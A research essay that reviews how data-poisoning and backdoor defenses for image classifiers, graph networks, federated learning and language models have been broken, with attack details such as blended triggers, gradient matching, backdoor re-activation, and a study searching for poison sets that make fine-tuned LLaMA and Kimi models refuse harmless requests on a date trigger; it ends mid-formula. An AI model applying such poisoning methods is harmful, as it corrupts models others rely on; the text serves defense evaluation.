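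Qi and colleagues thought poisoned images stand out because the network learns the trigger as a separate, very strong shortcut and ignores the rest of the image when the trigger is present. To prevent this, they left many of the images with the trigger correctly labeled. The trigger then doesn't always predict "truck", so the network has to combine it with the rest of the picture. This also weakens the backdoor, so they used faint, incomplete triggers in the training data and saved the full-strength trigger for the attack. In one version, the trigger was a second image blended over the whole picture. Each poisoned training image got a random half of the trigger's sixteen pieces at 15% opacity, and the test images got all sixteen at 20%.

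SPECTRE had removed at least 96% of the poisoned images from each of six older attacks, but it removed 7% of those from this method and none from a related method that uses small patches. After filtering and retraining, the two attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time. Across all four defenses, the lowest success rate was 62%.

The attack needs both of its techniques. When Qi and colleagues removed the correctly labeled images, SPECTRE detected two thirds of the poison, and the attack success rate after retraining fell to 9%. The attack must also use few mislabeled images, since the defenses began to detect it again when the number rose from the usual 150 to 1,000. The result still counts against SPECTRE, because its designers claimed success at very low poisoning rates too, but it might not count against a defense claimed only to stop heavy poisoning. No break in the poisoning literature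 is clearer. It brings the total to ten and resolves the doubt about the two entries from 2019.

### Backdoors that come back

Since most backdoor defenses work on a finished model, many are presented as removing a backdoor that is already there. The usual test is whether the original trigger still works. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) argued in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* that this test is too easy to pass, because the backdoor may still be in the model even when that trigger no longer works.

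They first measured how much of it was left. They picked out the neurons most involved in the backdoor and compared their activity, on images with the trigger, across three models: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one. The resulting score averages over the layers of the network

(S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)) / (1 − S(clean, backdoored))

where S is a standard measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical activity. The score is 0 if the repaired model behaves like a clean one and 1 if the repair changed nothing. It stayed high for several defenses that had cut the attack success rate nearly to zero.

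Zhu and colleagues then searched for a small change to the trigger that would reactivate the backdoor, much as evasion attacks search for a small change to an image. Each pixel could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, somewhat more than the 0.031 usual in evasion research. When the attacker had full access to the repaired model, the altered triggers worked between 85% and 98% of the time on average against six defenses on CIFAR-10. One of the six, SAU, had cut the original triggers' success rate to 2%, and the altered triggers raised it to 91%. An attacker who could only send queries and read the scores succeeded 43% of the time against SAU. The team also attacked two defenses for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and raised the success rate against the stronger one from 27% to 80%.

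If all eight count, the total rises from ten breaks to seventeen, since Neural Cleanse was already on the list. One of the seven additions is plain fine-tuning on clean data, which hardly counts as a proposed defense.

I would not count them all, though the control experiment that raises the doubt is Zhu and colleagues' own.

The same search also worked on models that had never had a backdoor, succeeding 62% of the time on average, compared with 79% for the repaired models. On CIFAR-10 with the main network design, the rates were 85% and 94%. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from ordinary evasion, which no backdoor defense is meant to stop. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images, at 40% against 71%, and the leftover backdoor clearly helps there. The result is good evidence that these repairs are incomplete, but weaker evidence that any particular one is broken.

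Machine unlearning, which tries to erase the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch, has had similar problems. People hoped to use it to remove poison that had already been identified. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), a paper on privacy, describes a test by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), who trained models on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, using both targeted and backdoor attacks. They then checked whether unlearning the poisoned part would produce a model like one trained on the clean data alone, and concluded that unlearning can't fully clean a poisoned model. The test covers targeted poisoning, where the survey had no breaks. But it doesn't add a definite number to the count of broken defenses, because unlearning is a general technique rather than a specific named defense.

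### Breaks that nobody listed

The count of ten to seventeen broken defenses is a minimum. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues classify about 45 poisoning attacks and credit only four papers with breaking defenses, yet papers that introduce new attacks commonly include a table of defenses the attacks get past. Qi and colleagues name six papers whose attacks were built to make poisoned and clean examples look alike inside the network. Only Tan and Shokri's is in the survey's table of breaks. In all six, the attacker controls training, so the strict objection applies to them as well.

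Some breaks also appear in papers that propose new defenses. Tang and colleagues, who account for four of the survey's eleven entries, showed that older defenses failed as part of their case for a new one, SCAn.

Some failures appear in the comparison results of other papers. When Qi and colleagues ran older attacks for reference, Activation Clustering removed none of the poison from a simple blending attack published in 2017, a year before the defense. The backdoor still worked 88% of the time. This is a break by a static attack, unless the defense's designers had limited their claim to heavier poisoning, but nobody announced it as one. Zhu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse left four of seven standard attacks at full strength. That failure is easier to excuse because Neural Cleanse looks for small patterns, and at least two of the four attacks spread their trigger over the whole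 image.

A thorough search would certainly find more results like these, but probably far fewer newly broken defenses, because researchers keep testing the same well-known ones. Abad and colleagues found the same habit among people who propose defenses. Forty attack papers that each beat some of the same ten defenses add at most ten to the count. Breaks that this search missed could plausibly double the count, but they would have to be spread much more widely than the ones it found to reach a share of the field similar to that of the early breaks.

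The count also excludes defenses for graph data and for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model, although some in both areas have been broken.

### Seven defenses before 2021

The comparison with evasion assumes that there were poisoning defenses to break. For backdoors, there hardly were. Abad and colleagues counted the backdoor defenses published at nine leading conferences on security and machine learning:

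| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 24 | 51 | 48 | 36 |

The total is 181, and the figure for 2025 is incomplete because one of the nine conferences had not yet met. The 183 defenses analyzed also include two popular ones from other venues, STRIP and Fine-Pruning. Only seven of the 181 appeared before 2021, so a team looking for backdoor defenses to break in 2020 would have found at most seven at these conferences. By comparison, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found nine evasion defenses to attack at a single conference in 2018. Research on evasion had started earlier. Researchers described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, while BadNets dates from 2017.

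Spectral Signatures, Neural Cleanse and ABS, three of the seven defenses, are on the survey's list of broken defenses. One of the other four is mathematically proven to work within its stated limits, which leaves six that an attacker could hope to defeat, and three of those have been broken. Tan and Shokri's attack on Spectral Signatures came out in May 2019, about five months after the conference that published the defense.

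Timing explains less of the record on indiscriminate poisoning, which is an older subject. The survey lists seventeen defenses against it, at least a dozen of them from before 2021 and some from more than a decade ago. Its table of breaks includes one of the seventeen, the paper behind the slab defense. A second broken defense may be stronger regularization, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. Several researchers had recommended it, but Koh and colleagues found that it can make poisoning worse, because a more strongly regularized model can't fit a few odd points without making errors elsewhere. Other studies in the survey found that regularization generally helps, so whether this counts as a break is unsettled.

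Timing also can't explain why so few defenses published after 2020 have been broken. The nine conferences published 90 backdoor defenses from 2021 to 2023, and attackers have had about three years or more to work on them. At the earlier rate of three in seven, about 39 would have been broken. The papers described here report two breaks that are hard to dispute, those of SCAn and SPECTRE, and at most eight if every re-activation result counts.

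That comparison is rough. Seven is a small sample, and the earliest defenses in a field are famous and attract attackers. The 90 also include defenses for federated and graph learning, which make up six of the fifteen from 2021. Still, a shortfall of about thirty is probably too large for these factors to explain. Before 2021 researchers broke few backdoor defenses because few existed, but they broke a good share of them. Since then the number of defenses has grown about twenty-five-fold, and the number of known breaks has not kept up.

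## What it costs to attack a poisoning defense

Fewer poisoning defenses than test-time defenses have been publicly broken, perhaps because each attempt to break a poisoning defense generally requires training a network, which takes much more computation than an evasion attack.

### Two optimization problems

For an image x with true label y and a finished network f, the evasion attacker solves

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over all allowed changes δ

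where L is the loss. The network stays fixed throughout, so one forward and one backward pass tell the attacker how each pixel affects L.

The poisoner's δ is a change to the training examples, and the problem has two levels:

maximize A(θ*) over all allowed changes δ, where θ* is the θ that minimizes T(θ, δ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, T is the loss on the clean and poisoned training examples together, and A measures how well the trained network achieves the attacker's goal. Cinà and colleagues show that one formula of this kind covers all three types of poisoning. For indiscriminate poisoning, A is the network's error on ordinary inputs. For a backdoor, A is high when the network gives the attacker's chosen answer on inputs with the trigger and correct answers on the rest. Koh and colleagues faced the same bilevel problem when they attacked outlier filters, but their models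 were linear and quick to train.

To improve the poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how A changes with δ. But δ affects A only through training. When training is complete, the slope of T is zero, because otherwise the training algorithm could still improve the network. If the attacker then alters the poison slightly, the parameters have to move to a new place where the slope is zero again. Working out that movement gives

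dA/dδ = −(∂A/∂θ) · H⁻¹ · (∂²T/∂θ∂δ)

The last factor measures how hard a change in the poison pushes on each parameter. The middle factor converts those pushes into parameter movements. It is the inverse of the Hessian H, a table of the second derivatives of T for every pair of parameters. The first factor measures how much the attacker gains when each parameter moves.

To see what H does, suppose the "network" is a single number θ. Training sets θ to the average of 100 values, one of them poisoned, by minimizing half the sum of the squared differences between θ and the values. H is then 100 and the last factor is −1, so raising the poisoned value by 1 raises θ by 1/100, as expected for an average.

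Cinà and colleagues note that the time needed to invert H grows with the cube of the number of network parameters, and the memory with the square. For a modest network with ten million parameters, H has 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Some methods compute the product in the formula without storing H, but Cinà and colleagues judge even these too slow for modern networks.

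### Shortcuts through training

Attackers therefore use approximations. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2021) describes the two main methods for poisoning a network that the victim will train from scratch.

The first is unrolling, in which the attacker runs a few steps of training and then computes the gradient backward through them, as if they were extra layers of the network. The MetaPoison attack does this for several networks at different stages of training, so that the poison doesn't depend on one starting point.

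The second method, gradient matching, avoids simulating the training. Suppose the attacker wants the network to give one particular picture, the target, a wrong label. The attacker computes the direction in which the parameters would have to move to learn that wrong label, and alters the poisoned images to make the following quantity small:

1 − cos(gradient for the target with its wrong label, average gradient for the poisoned images)

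The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, and each ordinary training step on the poisoned images then also trains the network to mislabel the target. The attacker computes the gradients and their cosine on a surrogate, a network trained in advance to stand in for the victim's.

Gradient matching takes little compute to produce the poison itself. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, the attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 training images, and the original version of the attack took 250 steps. That is 125,000 passes through the network, about as many as an evasion attack might use, although each pass takes more compute because the attacker has to differentiate a gradient. Feature collision, an older method that makes a poisoned image's internal representation in the network resemble the target's, takes even less compute. But Cinà and colleagues report that it stops working if the victim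 retrains the part of the network that produces those representations.

The attacker can't tell from any of these shortcuts whether the poison works. The gradients match on the surrogate at one moment in its training, but the victim's network starts from different random values and keeps changing. Finding out requires training a network on the poisoned data with the defense in place. If the attack then fails, the cause may be the shortcut rather than the defense, so a failed poisoning attack is even weaker evidence that a defense works than a failed evasion attack is.

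### Counting the passes

For illustration, an evasion attack that runs 100 steps on each of 1,000 test images takes 100,000 forward and backward passes. Training a network once on 50,000 images for 100 epochs (runs through the training data) takes 5 million. Whether a poisoning attack succeeds can depend on the random starting values and the order of the examples, so a careful tester would repeat the training with several random seeds. With eight seeds, the total is 40 million passes, 400 times as many as the evasion attack.

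*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs took 78 minutes on one GPU.

| | Passes | Time at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| One evasion attack | 100,000 | under a minute |
| One poisoning trial, one seed | 5 million | 39 minutes |
| One poisoning trial, eight seeds | 40 million | about 5 hours |
| 50 ideas for an evasion attack | 5 million | 39 minutes |
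| 50 ideas for a poisoning attack, eight seeds each | 2 billion | about 11 days |

The last two rows matter most, because people break defenses by trial and error, as Carlini and Wagner did with the best of the ten detectors they attacked.

This comparison somewhat overstates how much longer it takes to attack a poisoning defense. A sensible researcher would try each of the 50 ideas with one seed and repeat only the best, which takes about a day and a half. Some evasion attacks also need more compute. Those that broke the defenses of 2018 used up to 10,000 steps each, and at that rate, attacking 1,000 images takes as many passes through the network as training it twice.

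Measuring how often targeted poisoning succeeds also takes many training runs, because each trained network gives only one result, whether it mislabels the chosen picture. A network with a backdoor, by contrast, can be tested on a thousand images carrying the trigger. Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials for each attack in their main comparison. An attack that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 20 trials about 12% of the time. Yang and colleagues used 100 poisoned datasets in one of their tests, which gives a much better estimate but takes 100 training runs for each version of the defense.

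### The same backdoor at 3% and at 80%

To save money, testers usually try very few sets of poisoned examples. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading this can be. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3-8B on data containing a few poisoned examples. In one of their three main settings, the backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests whenever a certain date appeared in the prompt. Within each setting, they varied only which examples to poison, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, target behavior and number of poisoned examples fixed. Across the three settings, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

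In a small version of the refusal test, 82% of randomly chosen sets of four poisoned examples never triggered the behavior. Someone who tried five random sets would see all five fail 37% of the time, and might well attribute the failures to a defense that had done nothing.

The strength of individual examples didn't predict the strength of a set either. When the team built a set one example at a time, always adding the best available, the attack's success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. With four copies of the single best example, it was 0%. So an attacker can't just rate each example and take the top four. Muhamed and colleagues tried many methods that rate examples separately, mostly using gradients, and sets with higher ratings sometimes made weaker attacks. With a small language model, one such method found sets with better ratings when it could choose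 from 50,000 examples instead of 900, but the success rate of its best choice fell from 36% to 16%.

Instead, they fine-tuned the model on several hundred random sets, used the results to train a second model to predict which sets would work, and tested only the most promising ones. With 1,500 fine-tuning runs, this method reached 72% on the small refusal test, compared with 39% for the best of 1,500 random sets and 4% for the average random set.

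Each small run took about three minutes on one high-end graphics processor. One search took about 76 hours of processor time, which the team priced at roughly $75 to $150. Full-size runs took about 40 minutes each, so 1,500 of them would take 1,000 hours. The team avoided most of that by learning from small runs and then testing about ten sets at full size. For the refusal backdoor, the set they found succeeded 80% of the time, compared with an average of 20% for random sets.

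The paper reports no tests of these sets against an active defense, so it does not add to the count of broken defenses. It does show that the usual tests, which choose the poison at random, can miss most of an attack's strength. A search costs $150, so price alone would not stop many research groups from running better tests, at least for fine-tuning.

The outcome of even a careful search depends on details of training. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and kept the poison they had already selected. The attack never worked when each training step used all the data, but it reached 71% with some seeds when each step used a small random batch, which is the more common practice. A tester who had trained only on all the data at once would have concluded that more clean data solves the problem.

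### Models that outsiders cannot afford to train

Rando and colleagues point out that poisoning is even harder to test in the largest language models. A rigorous test of a backdoor needs one model trained on the poisoned data and another trained on clean data. A single training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars, so hardly anyone outside the companies that build these models could pay for two, let alone for 50 attempts with eight seeds. The models also go through several stages of training, and a later stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one, so a test that covers only one stage may give the wrong result.

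The argument applies mainly to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage. Fine-tuning an existing model is far cheaper, even for a very large model. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial service that gave them no access to the model's internals. After 200 runs, they raised the refusal backdoor's success rate to 72%, compared with an average of 16% for random sets.

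The cost of training language models cannot explain why fewer poisoning defenses than test-time defenses were publicly broken in earlier work, which mostly studied image classifiers. The networks usually used to test those defenses train in an hour or two.

### Defenses that count on the attacker's costs

Some defenders treat the resources that poisoning requires as part of the protection. Yang and colleagues argue that adapting an attack to their defense would be prohibitive, and Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) argue the same about theirs in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so these are not independent opinions.

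*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* presents EPIC, a defense based on the observation that only some poisoned images are effective. In a gradient-matching attack on a network trained from scratch, about 8% of the 500 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed. During training, the gradients of these images moved away from those of the rest of their class and from one another. EPIC periodically groups the training images by gradient and drops any image that is alone in its group. It cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from about 95% to 90%.

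An attacker who knows this would want to keep the effective poisoned images close together. Koh and colleagues did this by repeating one poisoned point, but that isn't allowed here because the attacker may only make small changes to existing images. Yang and colleagues say that the attacker would have to give the poisoned images similar gradients throughout training, and that this makes the optimization prohibitive. They also mention choosing the starting images more cleverly, but leave that for future work.

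This is a reasonable guess about the cost, because such an attacker would have to follow the training process, but it is only a guess. In their main experiments, the team ran existing attacks, and for training from scratch they used poisoned datasets that others had published, so that the results would be easy to reproduce. These attacks were therefore static. The team also left open the choice of starting images, which is close to the choice that made the difference between 3% and 80% for Muhamed and colleagues, though that was in a language model and with a different kind of poison.

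The argument about how much computation an attack needs is weakest in another setting where Yang and colleagues tested EPIC. There the victim trains only the last layer of a known network and keeps the rest fixed, which an attacker can simulate quickly and fairly exactly. EPIC reduced one attack's success rate from 86% to 1% in this setting. If an attack adapted to EPIC would also fail there, the reason has to be something other than computation.

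Liu and colleagues' defense adds two kinds of noise to the training images. "Friendly" noise is the largest change to each image that leaves the network's output nearly the same, and the other kind is random and changes in every epoch. Liu and colleagues concede that an attacker could allow for the friendly noise, but they argue that preparing for every pattern of random noise would take too much computation. If the noise moves each of p pixels either up or down, there are 2ᵖ possible patterns.

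An attacker doesn't need to consider all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible patterns for a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels. Over 80 epochs, the victim's network sees each poisoned image with at most 80 different patterns. The poison has to work on average over patterns like these, and an attacker can estimate that average from a sample. Athalye and colleagues had broken a randomized evasion defense this way, after its designers made the same argument. People judge encryption by how much computation the most efficient known attack takes, whereas Liu and colleagues' figure of 2ᵖ is for an attack that nobody would choose.

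Liu and colleagues also ran a more sensible test, using Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that hides its trigger during training, to prepare poison under random samples of the noise.

| Attack | Success without the defense | Success with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.5% ± 7.6 | 21.5% ± 8.4 |
| Adapted to the random noise | 80.3% ± 8.1 | 31.1% ± 9.5 |
| Adapted to both kinds of noise | 79.1% ± 8.3 | 30.5% ± 9.4 |

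The paper's conclusion that the adapted attacks fail, because the results lie within a standard deviation of one another, is too strong. The attack gained almost ten points at the first attempt, and the error margins are probably too wide. They exactly match the formula √(p(1 − p)/24), where p here is the success rate. That formula is right for 24 trials that each either succeed or fail completely, but each of the 24 poisoned datasets produced a success rate measured on 1,000 images, and such rates usually vary less. The rise could still be due to chance, and even if it is real, most of the defense's effect survived. That may be because the noise is as large as the attacker's own changes and masks them, which would be a real strength of the defense but unrelated to the number of patterns.

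Both teams also advertise their defenses as fast, which undercuts the claim that attacking them takes a lot of computing time. An attacker who wants to test poison against a defense has to run the defense, which takes as much computing time as it does for the defender. Training with Liu and colleagues' noise for 80 epochs took 37 minutes. Geiping and colleagues' defense took up to four and a half hours on the same equipment, so attacking it by trial and error takes much longer.

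### A masked gradient in a poisoning attack

Geiping and colleagues adapt adversarial training to poisoning. Throughout training, the defender picks random images as pretend targets, creates poison aimed at them, and teaches the network the correct labels anyway. In their tests, this cut gradient matching's success rate from 90% to zero in 20 trials, and MetaPoison's from about 70% to 10%.

Geiping and colleagues took adaptive attacks more seriously than most, and remarked that poisoning researchers had not used them as rigorously as evasion researchers had. They tried two ways of adapting the attack to the defense. The better one was to train the attacker's surrogate model with exactly the same defense, so that its gradients would resemble the victim's. The other was to include the defense's changes to the images while optimizing the poison, which weakened the attack. They attributed this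 to gradient masking, meaning that the extra changes made the poison too hard to optimize.

In evasion research, masked gradients had often hidden a weak defense. Geiping and colleagues dropped the weaker attack, as is also standard for evasion, and judged their defense by the stronger one instead of counting the masking as protection. They also had a separate explanation for the result. In the defended network, poisoned images no longer gathered around the target, and those that came close took on the target's label instead of changing it. They did not build an attack aimed at this behavior. Their evidence is better than a claim that attacks would require too many resources, but it covers only the attacks they tried.

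A defense can still be useful if attacking it takes a lot of compute, but calling that amount "prohibitive" is too vague to refute. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that a claim of security against poisoning should state how much optimization the attacker can do. For example, a defender might claim that a defense holds against anyone who can train up to 1,000 networks. An attack that succeeded after training 500 would refute that claim. The claim would also need updating as search methods become more efficient. On a small language model, Muhamed and colleagues reached a success rate of 68% after about 370 runs, while a reinforcement-learning method they tried for comparison needed about 6,500 to reach 74%.

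### Backdoors that need no optimization

However, many poisoning attacks don't involve a bilevel problem. BadNets chose its yellow square without computing a gradient or a Hessian, and needed to train only one network to show that it worked.

Adaptive attacks can be nearly as simple. Qi and colleagues needed some insight into why SPECTRE and three other filters worked in order to get past them, but the only computing they needed was to train ordinary image classifiers. Trying 50 ideas for such an attack with one seed each, then repeating the best, would take the day and a half worked out above with ordinary training. It takes longer against a filter because the defender trains a network, removes the suspicious images and trains again. In Yang and colleagues' timings, the slower of two well-known filters took about 2.6 times as long as ordinary training, which brings the total to about four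 days on one processor. Tramèr and colleagues spent an average of a little under five days on each evasion defense they broke.

Attacks on a finished model, such as Zhu and colleagues' re-activation of repaired backdoors, can be cheaper still, because they require no new training.

Cinà and colleagues confirm that attacks with a ready-made trigger take less computing, but add that they may be less effective and easier to detect. They also say that backdoors built by bilevel methods are better at getting past existing defenses. Some backdoor defenses may therefore be breakable only by attacks that take more computing, but few defenders have checked. According to the survey, researchers have tested around fifty defenses on triggers that cover a small patch of the image, but only one on patch backdoors built by bilevel optimization.

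The survey lists no breaks of defenses against targeted poisoning, where the attacker usually has to optimize every poisoned image and gets one result per trained network. In this respect, the record fits the explanation that fewer poisoning defenses have been broken because attacking them takes more work.

The shortfall of about thirty breaks among the backdoor defenses of 2021 to 2023 is what most needs explaining. For many of these defenses, a first serious attempt would take a few days on one processor. The computing time makes such attempts slower and more tedious than breaking an evasion defense, and it probably discourages some people, but it can't explain most of the missing breaks. If it did, breaks should be much more common in areas such as graph learning, where models are quick to train.

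## Graph and federated learning, where poisoning tests are cheaper

Graph learning and federated learning offer a fairly independent check on whether the computation needed for testing limits how many poisoning defenses are broken, because the count of ten to seventeen broken defenses left out both fields. Graph networks are usually small and train quickly. In federated learning, attackers see the model repeatedly during training.

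### Fake citations

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In Cora ML, one of the two graphs that researchers in this field use most, the nodes are 2,485 scientific papers and the edges are 5,069 citations between them. A graph neural network sorts the nodes into classes, here seven research topics. In the standard design, the graph convolutional network or GCN, each layer computes

H′ = σ(A′HW)

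where H holds the current features of every node (at the start, which words each paper contains), A′ averages each node's features with its neighbors', W holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A typical GCN for Cora ML has one hidden layer of 16 or 64 units, which is tiny compared with an image classifier.

The attacker adds edges, such as fake citations, or deletes them, before training (poisoning) or after it (evasion). Either way, the attacker may want to lower accuracy on all test nodes or to get one particular node misclassified.

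### Seven defenses chosen in advance

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) collected 49 defenses from major conferences and journals. Hardly any of the designers had tried an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, the team sorted the defenses by how they work and picked seven from across the categories, usually the most cited. They then attacked all seven with both evasion and poisoning, and reported every result.

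To poison the whole graph, they computed gradients through the training process itself. If A is the table of edges and P is the attacker's changes to it, plain gradient descent ends at the parameters

θ = θ₀ − η Σ ∇L(θₖ; A + P)

where θ₀ is the random starting point, η is the step size, L is the training loss, and the sum runs over the training steps. Every term depends on P, so the attacker can work backward through the steps and find out how adding or deleting any edge would change the finished network's errors. This is the unrolling that attackers of image classifiers can afford for only a few steps. Against a plain GCN, one of the team's attacks unrolled 100 rounds of training.

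Edges are either present or absent, which makes them hard to change in small steps. The new attack, Meta-PGD, treats each entry of P as the probability of changing the corresponding edge. It adjusts these probabilities using gradients and scales them back whenever the expected number of changes exceeds the budget. It then draws 100 random sets of changes and keeps the most harmful one.

To compare defenses across attack budgets, the team plotted accuracy against the share of edges changed and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on all test nodes, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, since a defender who does worse than that should ignore the edges too. These areas were on average 40% smaller under the adaptive attacks than under static attacks prepared on an undefended GCN.

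| Setting | Main attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, all test nodes | gradients through training | SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 24% with 2.5% of edges changed |
| Evasion, all test nodes | gradients on the finished network | SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 9% with 5% of edges changed |
| Poisoning, single nodes | edges found by evasion, reused | most defenses little or no better than a plain GCN |
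| Evasion, single nodes | trying possible edges one by one | most defenses little or no better than a plain GCN |

On Cora ML, SVD-GCN had by far the lowest accuracy. At the same poisoning budget, about 127 changed citations, the other six defenses and the undefended GCN all kept an accuracy between 70% and 80%. The 40% loss of measured robustness therefore means that much of the defenses' reported advantage disappeared, not necessarily that their accuracy collapsed. Almost half of the defenses did worse than a plain GCN, and most of the rest were about equal to it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept a real advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported.

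If anything, these comparisons favored the defenses. Mujkanovic and colleagues first tuned the settings of each defense, and of the plain GCN, to make it as robust as possible without losing accuracy on clean data. Their poisoning attacks on single nodes were also weaker than they could have been, because they only reused edges found by evasion attacks. In the attacks on the whole graph, optimizing the edges through the training process almost always did more damage than reusing them.

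A strict count of broken poisoning defenses would leave out Jaccard-GCN, because its designers tested it only against evasion. The designers of the other six all tested them against poisoning.

### Half an hour for one, three days for another

Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between papers that have too few words in common. An attacker can evade this filter by using only edges that it keeps, and a first working attack took about half an hour.

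SVD-GCN took about three days. It replaces the table of edges with a simplified version that preserves only the strongest patterns, because an earlier attack had mostly disturbed the weak ones. The gradient through this simplification is very unstable. The team got around it much as Athalye and colleagues had got around rounding in 2018, by computing gradients through a better-behaved substitute:

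S(A + P) ≈ S(A) + P ∘ W

Here S is the simplification, W weights each possible edge by how much of it the simplification would preserve, and ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The resulting attack mostly added edges to nodes that already had many, because the defense lets such edges through. An earlier adaptive attack by SVD-GCN's designers did much less damage.

Poisoning ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up version of the graph during training, took several tricks. When the team reused edges found by an evasion attack, the poisoning worked only if the victim's training started from the same random numbers as the attacker's. To fix this, they trained several networks from different random starts and attacked a randomly chosen one at each step. Because ProGNN is slow to train, they left its slowest component out of these networks, then tested the finished attack on the complete defense.

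Most of the experiments can be repeated within a few hours on one ordinary GPU, although those on ProGNN and GRAND are likely to take several days. In this respect, graph poisoning resembles the evasion work of 2017 to 2020, when the attackers' own time limited the work more than computing time did.

### What seven out of seven is worth

Nobody knows how many backdoor defenses attackers have tried and failed to break, so the known breaks can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven defenses before attacking them, so their results would have included any that held up. None of the seven was as robust as its designers had reported.

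If the seven were a random sample from a large set of defenses, 65% of which had overstated robustness, all seven would be overstated only about 5% of the time. The true share is therefore probably higher. However, the team preferred well-known defenses with public code, and obscure ones could be better or worse.

They also left out two categories, which together hold 13 of the 49 defenses. Ten of the 13 use adversarial training or something close to it. The team had several reasons for skipping these, including computing time. Even on small graphs, a proper poisoning attack would have to unroll many smaller attacks inside every training run.

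Still, four people tested a seventh of the published defenses in a single paper. All the known breaks of backdoor defenses from 2021 to 2023 together cover a smaller share.

### Graph defenses in 2026

The roughly 2,700 altered graphs from these attacks now serve as a ready-made test. *GPromptShield* (2026), which proposes a new graph defense, uses them as a minimum standard. Mujkanovic and colleagues had warned against treating them as more than that. They point out that if SVD-GCN were new today, it would partly pass a version of the test that lacked the graphs designed against it.

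Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) later published a much larger re-evaluation, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight recent defenses on six graphs, again covering both evasion and poisoning. GNNGuard did best on graphs where neighbors tend to share a class. When the attacker could change one edge, poisoning made it misclassify 5.9% of target nodes on average. GNNGuard was also one of the seven defenses in the earlier study, but the two results don't conflict because Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed to bypass a particular defense.

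Two of their other findings make the high scores less impressive. A crude attack that picks edges using only each node's features and number of connections beat all the sophisticated ones in 18 of 45 poisoning tests against defended networks, so the static attacks were probably weak tests of the defenses. On a graph called Chameleon, GNNGuard got a perfect score by deleting every edge.

Keeping training compute low also depends on using small graphs. On a graph with 169,343 nodes, only three of the seven attacks and two undefended networks finished within the 120-hour limit.

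### One dishonest client in a hundred

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay on many separate devices. Google uses it for Gboard, a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices, called clients. Each client trains the model a little on its own data and sends back the change, called an update. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts the next round.

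In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' data, so it can't filter out poisoned examples. Averaging the clients' updates is also easy to abuse. If 99 honest clients report values for one parameter that add up to S, a dishonest client that wants the average to be v can report 100v − S. *GuardFed* (2025) recounts a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no fixed weighting of the updates can withstand even one client that can send anything.

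Robust aggregation replaces the average of clients' updates with a rule that is harder to manipulate. The median rule takes the middle value for each parameter. Trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Krum selects the single client update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbors. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then averages the values nearest the median. The claims made for the last three are unusually bold and precise. Trimmed mean and Krum are meant to tolerate dishonest behavior of any kind by just under half of the clients, and Bulyan by just under a quarter.

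In federated learning, an attacker who controls some clients has a far easier problem than the usual bilevel one. The attacker receives the current model each round and can run the aggregation rule, which is a short calculation, before sending an update.

### Lies within the normal range

Designers of robust aggregation had assumed that a harmful update must look very different from the honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that many small changes can do the job. Honest clients disagree with one another, so there is room to hide. The attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter from the compromised clients alone, and has all of them report

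μ + zσ

To choose z, the attacker works out how many honest clients must report a more extreme value for the false value to become the median. With 24 compromised clients out of 50, two are enough. In a normal distribution, two clients in 50 should lie more than about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so z can be 1.75.

That example is favorable to the attacker. In most of their experiments, Baruch and colleagues used 12 compromised clients out of 51, for which the same formula gives a limit of only about 0.6 against trimmed mean. They used values up to 1.5, and the attack still worked.

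The network normally reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the clients compromised and z set to 1, it lost 66% of that accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under trimmed mean. It lost only 28% under plain averaging, because the honest majority diluted the false values. But a server can't go back to averaging, because the attacker could then use one client for the older, cruder attack.

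The team also planted backdoors by training a network with a trigger while keeping each parameter inside the permitted range. With 24% of clients compromised, the trigger worked on more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images under all three rules, compared with 7% under plain averaging.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, adapted the attack to each rule. In every round, they maximize

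sᵀ(w − w′)

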